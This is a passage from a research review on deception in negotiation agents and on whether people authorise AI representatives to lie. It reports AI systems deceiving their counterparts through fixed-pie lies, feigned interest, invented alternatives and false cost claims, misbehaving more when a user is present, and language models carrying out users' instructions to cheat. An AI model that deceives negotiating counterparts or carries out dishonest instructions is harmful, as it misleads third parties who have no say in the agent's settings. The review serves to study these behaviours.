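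Pilot showed only moderate emotion in the first two negotiations. It expressed anger only at rejected offers in the third, when there was no later negotiation to spoil. It asked for favours only after learning what people wanted, and used friendly phrases to encourage cooperation. Pilot won, but no version of it competed without bluffing or anger, so the win doesn't show that either worked.

The misrepresentation game leaves out bluffs like this one because both sides get nothing if talks fail. Gratch and colleagues suggest adding payoffs for failed talks to the model. A reversed counteroffer would be little help against such a bluff, because it tests how someone ranks the items, not what they could get elsewhere.

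### What language models do

Designers programmed LyingAgent and Pilot to misstate things, but Lewis, Yarats and colleagues showed in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) that a program can also learn to do this. They trained neural networks on negotiations between people over books, hats and balls, then had them practise against another model. Without being programmed to, the networks sometimes feigned interest in an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could later give it up as a compromise.

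In most newer research, language models bargain with each other, so the results show more about how often they mislead than about whether people would believe them. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), training models to get better deals made them stronger bargainers but less honest. Training both sides together led to aggressive bargaining rather than cooperation. This favoured sellers and left the two sides with less in total than the untrained models achieved.

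Models can also mislead without an obvious falsehood. In an example from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), two countries negotiate over a shared river, and one country's model is prompted to deceive. That country's top priority is irrigation, but its model leads the other side to believe that it is hydropower, which is the other side's own top priority. This is much like a fixed-pie lie, and the deceptive model gets more points. Counting false statements barely detects the deception because the model words its messages cautiously, but comparing the other side's beliefs with the truth reveals it much more clearly.

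Bluffs and other hard-to-check claims seem to be more common when price is the only issue. *PieArena* (2026) found that models often lied more in these negotiations than in ones with several issues. One model's lying rate rose from 6% to 47%. With only a price to discuss, models have to persuade each other with stories about costs, deadlines or rival offers. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) likewise found that some models invented BATNAs, and *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a false claim about costs in a negotiation between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.

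A fixed-pie lie succeeds only if the agent also learns what the other side wants and uses that knowledge to make offers that benefit itself. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that language models modelled the other side's preferences well but did not reliably get better deals as a result. The models often responded to what the other side wanted without asking for something valuable in return.

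Some false statements may be failures rather than tactics. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between language models, including some with the books, hats and balls from 2017. In some runs, one agent could consult a simulated user. Access to the user roughly doubled the rate of misconduct towards the other side, such as misstating earlier offers or threatening to turn to buyers who didn't exist. Agents with a user got better deals on average, but the misconduct was not correlated with how well they did. Pan and colleagues therefore consider it more a failure of the agents than a way of winning.

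## When do people authorise an agent to deceive for them?

When an agent bargains on someone's behalf, that person may get to decide whether it lies. *Social decisions and fairness change when people’s interests are represented by autonomous agents* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four experiments in which people behaved better when a computer agent acted for them. Research on human go-betweens, by contrast, suggests that people behave worse when someone else acts for them.

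In the first study, 197 people each had 20 lottery tickets and offered some to a stranger. Those who programmed an agent to make the offer offered 7.2 tickets on average, and those who made it themselves offered 6.4 (p = .043). In the second study, 198 people received an offer of only two or three tickets out of 20. People who decided on the spot accepted it 62% of the time, and those who had programmed an agent accepted it 39% of the time. De Melo and colleagues count refusing as fair because people gave up tickets rather than accept an unequal split.

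To program the agent, people had to say in advance whether it should accept each possible offer from 0 to 20. In the third experiment, some people made the same choices in advance for themselves, with no agent involved, and they were just as likely to refuse a bad offer as people who programmed an agent. De Melo and colleagues conclude that planning for every case makes people rely on general rules such as fairness.

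The fourth experiment reused the phone sale from the 2011 study of anger, with a stingy buyer. Sellers who acted through an agent conceded 80 points on average, while those who negotiated directly conceded 266. Only 23% of the agents reached a deal, compared with 44% of the sellers who negotiated directly. So "fairer" here meant conceding less to an unfair buyer rather than being more considerate.

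*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* reports a similar effect with self-driving cars, which people programmed to cooperate more than they would have when driving themselves. Gratch said in comments published by Military Embedded Systems that the team had expected representatives to make people more selfish. But none of the 2018 tasks gave anyone a chance to lie, so they are only indirect evidence about deception.

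### Seventeen tactics

Mell and colleagues asked about deception directly in their 2020 paper. They wrote the Agent Negotiation Tactics Inventory (ANTI), a questionnaire with 17 tactics that an agent might use. People rate each from 1, "I would never authorize this", to 7, "I would certainly authorize this". The tactics fall into five groups, with these average ratings in the paper's three studies:

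| Group | Example | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough bargaining | Opening with a demand far above what you hope to get | 5.18 | 5.23 | 4.96 |
| Withholding information | Hiding your real bottom line | 5.09 | 5.12 | 5.19 |
| Positive emotion | Seeming to care about the opponent's welfare | 4.87 | 5.14 | 5.23 |
| Misrepresentation | Misstating your goals and interests | 3.69 | 3.54 | 3.77 |
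| Negative emotion | Showing anger to extract concessions | 3.40 | 3.20 | 3.72 |

The fixed-pie lie and a bluff about one's alternatives would count as misrepresentation. On average, people lean slightly against both misrepresentation and strategic anger.

Mell and colleagues combine misrepresentation, withholding and negative emotion into a single deception scale. They regard withholding as lying by omission, and found that people who approve of one of the three tend to approve of the others. That correlation doesn't make withholding deceptive. Hiding your bottom line is ordinary caution in a negotiation, and many people who would never lie do it. Someone who would certainly authorise every kind of withholding, but never a false statement or a manipulative emotion, would score 2.8 on the scale rather than 1.

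The scale also leaves out positive emotion, which Mell and colleagues see as a way of building rapport. Yet in one of the positive-emotion items, the agent makes the opponent think it likes them personally. Because a program does not like anyone, this is at least as misleading as withholding a bottom line.

### Experience, good and bad

In Study 1, 741 people imagined negotiating over something important, such as a car or a home, either themselves or by programming an agent to do it. Those who imagined programming an agent approved of more deception, averaging 4.17 on the scale compared with 3.86 for those negotiating themselves (p = .001), a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

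People who considered themselves experienced negotiators also approved of more deception, but experience accounted for less than 3% of the variation in people's answers (r = .16). It mattered mainly when people imagined negotiating for themselves. With an agent, novices approved of nearly as much deception as experts did. In *When Bots Do the Negotiating*, a USC press release (Blumenthal, 2020), Gale Lucas suggests this is because novices may doubt that they can carry out these tactics, or feel uncomfortable using them, but "have no problem programming an agent to do that".

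The measure of experience may partly reflect confidence, because people rated their own experience "at negotiating good deals/prices" on a scale from novice to expert. Someone who haggles often but badly might give a low rating.

Mell and colleagues suspected that experienced people approve of deception because others have treated them badly. In Study 2, they asked 173 people how pleasant their past negotiations had been. The results did not support the simple version of this idea. Experienced people remembered their negotiations as more pleasant (r = .51), and the pleasantness of people's memories barely correlated with how much deception they approved of.

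Mell and colleagues found that, among people with the same amount of negotiating experience, those with more negative memories of it approved of more deception. This link doesn't appear across all 173 people because the most experienced had both more positive memories and a greater tolerance for deception. The study can't show that the bad experiences came first, since people who are willing to deceive may also provoke nastier negotiations.

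In Study 2, average approval of deception was again higher when people programmed an agent (4.00) than when they did not (3.74), but with the smaller sample the difference was not significant (p = .18).

### Ten minutes with a tough agent

In Study 3, Mell and colleagues gave 190 participants a bad experience instead of asking them to remember one. The participants were told that they had just bought an agent to negotiate for them, and they programmed it by filling in the ANTI. Before sending it out, each spent ten minutes on IAGO dividing 20 items with what they thought was another participant's agent. They could then change their own agent's settings.

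The opponent was one of four agents. Two were fair, the polite Pinocchio and the rude Grumpy from the 2017 study. If someone complained "Your offer sucks!", Grumpy replied "Well, so does your face!" The other two, the polite Cheshire and the rude RedQueen, were tough. They opened by claiming nearly everything, made a moderate concession when the person objected, and then made only much smaller ones. None of the four lied, and all answered questions about their preferences honestly.

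The tough agents averaged 36.6 points and their human opponents 24.7. The fair agents averaged 32.0 and their opponents 30.0. Politeness made no difference to the points or to how much deception people approved of afterwards.

Mell, Lucas and Gratch, in *Welcome to the Real World* (2018), had already published some results of this experiment, including separate figures for lies and negative emotion. These were the average ratings before and after the negotiation:

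| | After a tough agent | After a fair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deception scale | 4.10 → 4.32 | 4.30 → 3.99 |
| Misrepresentation | 3.63 → 4.09 | 3.96 → 3.84 |
| Negative emotion | 3.59 → 3.99 | 3.93 → 3.50 |

Scores on the deception scale fell significantly after people bargained with a fair agent (p = .03), but the rise after bargaining with a tough one was not significant (p = .16). The two groups' changes differed significantly from each other (p = .02). So how an agent bargains affects what people authorise next, but the clearest change is that fair treatment made them less willing to deceive.

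Mell and colleagues emphasise the opposite, writing that people who faced a tough negotiator were "much more willing to tell their agent to lie", and that meeting tough negotiators is enough "to make them forsake their qualms and embrace deception". The separate figures give this some support. Approval of misrepresentation rose by almost half a point after a tough agent, and the change differed significantly from the one after a fair agent (p = .03). The deception scale partly hides this rise because approval of withholding fell whichever agent people had met. But neither paper reports a test of the rise on its own, and "embrace" overstates it, since approval reached only about 4, the middle of the scale.

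The two groups already differed before anyone had met an agent, so some of the later change may be regression to the mean. The tough condition also had 110 people, while the fair one had 80. Mell and colleagues excluded participants who ran out of time. Fair agents left most items undivided until late, so this rule may have removed more slow participants from the fair condition.

The study also had no group that filled in the ANTI twice without negotiating in between. Approval of positive emotion and of withholding fell in both groups, so people may simply give lower ratings the second time. If so, part of the fall after a fair agent was not caused by fairness.

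It is also unclear why a tough but honest opponent would make people more willing to lie. Copying the agent should have made them more favourable to tough bargaining, but their approval of it did not change. Nor were they just making up for a low score, since the effect remained after accounting for points. Mell and colleagues suggest that people respond to hard play with whatever hard tactics they have, without matching the kind used against them, but the researchers did not ask participants why they had changed their settings.

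### Approving a lie and telling one

The ANTI measures what people say they would authorise. Study 3 came closer to a real decision than the first two studies because participants expected their agent to negotiate for prize money. Still, Mell and colleagues measured only the agents' settings, not any lies the agents told.

Other work on IAGO has recorded people's own lies. In *Unraveling the Tapestry of Deception and Personality*, Jahan and Mell (2024) used records from 64 people and counted a false claim about one's preferences or BATNA as a lie. Those who had lied were less likely to say afterwards that they had been truthful. This suggests that people are fairly candid about deception on a questionnaire, but these participants were describing what they had already done, whereas the ANTI asks about tactics in advance.

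In the larger group of 258 people, those who scored higher on the personality trait of openness to experience were more likely to say both that they had been truthful and that deception was necessary to succeed. People's views of what a negotiation requires can therefore differ from how they say they behaved.

Being out of sight may also make lying easier. In a 2025 study, Jahan and Mell told people that an avatar would show their real expressions if they shared their webcam. Those who declined lied more than twice as often as those who shared. However, people chose whether to share, and anyone planning to lie had a reason to keep the camera off. Believing they faced an AI rather than a human made no significant difference to how often people lied.

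### Why do the results conflict?

Mell and colleagues think the two ways of programming an agent may explain why their results differ from those of 2018. De Melo's participants had to specify a response to every offer, which may have kept them thinking about fairness. With the ANTI, people answer questions about general tactics, and they may find it easier to excuse a tactic in general than an unfair response to a particular offer.

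Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) partly tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, although they studied cheating rather than negotiation. In their first experiment, 597 participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned as many cents as the number they reported for each roll, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to delegate the reports to a program, and the way they instructed it varied. A second experiment, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate and gave very similar results.

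| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program with a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program trained on example reports that the participant chose | about 50% |
| A program with a goal set between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated most when they could leave the details to the program. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan compares delegation to a buffer that lowers people's sense of accountability. In the goal-setting condition, any position short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues looked at the size of the misreporting instead.

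This supports Mell and colleagues' idea that the form of the instructions matters. Writing a rule for each roll is much like deciding on every possible offer, and people who delegated this way were the most honest of those who delegated. They were still less honest than people who reported for themselves, which suggests that planning for every case does not always make people behave better.

The ANTI also doesn't fit neatly at the vague end, because people who approve of an agent that "intentionally misrepresents" their goals are explicitly endorsing deception, whereas they can set a dial towards profit without mentioning lying. If deniability were all that mattered, the ANTI should discourage deception about as much as explicit rules do.

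A simpler possibility is that delegation affects fairness and honesty differently. The 2018 participants decided how to share tickets with another person or whether to refuse a bad offer, whereas misreporting a die roll has no obvious victim. Settling the question would require an experiment in which people program agents for the same negotiation, some with general tactics and others with a full set of responses, and both groups have an opportunity to lie.

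In one experiment, Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine representatives. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. But in a tax task, people asked machines to cheat slightly more, telling them to declare 83% of income on average, against 85% for humans.

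The representatives differed much more. Human representatives carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60% to 95%. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old, so newer ones may refuse more or less often. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on that specific kind of misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was much less effective.

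### Who decides how honest an agent is?

In *The power to harm*, Gratch and Fast (2022) argue that AI assistants give people a new power to dictate the ethical values an assistant follows, because users can tell it how to do a job as well as what to do. Users could also get around the social and regulatory checks on bad behaviour. Research on human intermediaries suggests that people who act through someone else can believe they are behaving ethically while showing less concern for those affected. They also receive less blame and expect less retaliation.

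An intermediary who refuses to lie is one such check, and Köbis and colleagues' results suggest that replacing people with obedient software weakens it. In the 2018 experiments, however, people who programmed an agent made more generous offers, which counts against the broader claim. Using an assistant may remove the guilt of facing someone, but setting one up can also make people think about cases they would otherwise have handled on impulse.

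In a short statement in *How AI Will Change the Workplace*, Gratch (2023) says that most people in face-to-face negotiations follow norms of fairness and feel guilty about taking advantage. With an AI assistant, he says, they are more likely to call for deception and emotional manipulation "to extract unfair deals". The 2020 studies support only a weaker claim, because they did not compare assistants with face-to-face negotiation, and the effect of having an agent was modest in Study 1 and not significant in Study 2.

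Mell and colleagues conclude that people care about how their representative behaves as well as what it wins, and may reject an agent whose designers ignore this. In Blumenthal's press release, the researchers say that if people become more deceptive with experience, "designers of bots could account for this". Mell adds that the team doesn't want people to be less ethical, and that learning to build devious agents helps them learn to combat such agents' tactics.

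"Account for" could mean protecting people from deceptive agents, but it could also mean building agents that deceive whenever their users want them to. Building such agents would serve users but harm the people they negotiate with, who have no say in the agents' settings. It might also not be what most users want, since average approval of misrepresentation was below the midpoint of the scale in all three studies.

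Whether people authorise deception also depends on how designers ask them. De Melo and colleagues recommend letting users customise their agents, because thinking through possible cases seems to make people fairer. Köbis and colleagues warn against controls that let users claim not to know how a machine will carry out their instructions. A negotiation app could ask people to approve each false claim before its agent makes it, instead of offering a dial marked "aggressive". It could also avoid asking just after a hard negotiation, when people may be more willing to approve a lie.
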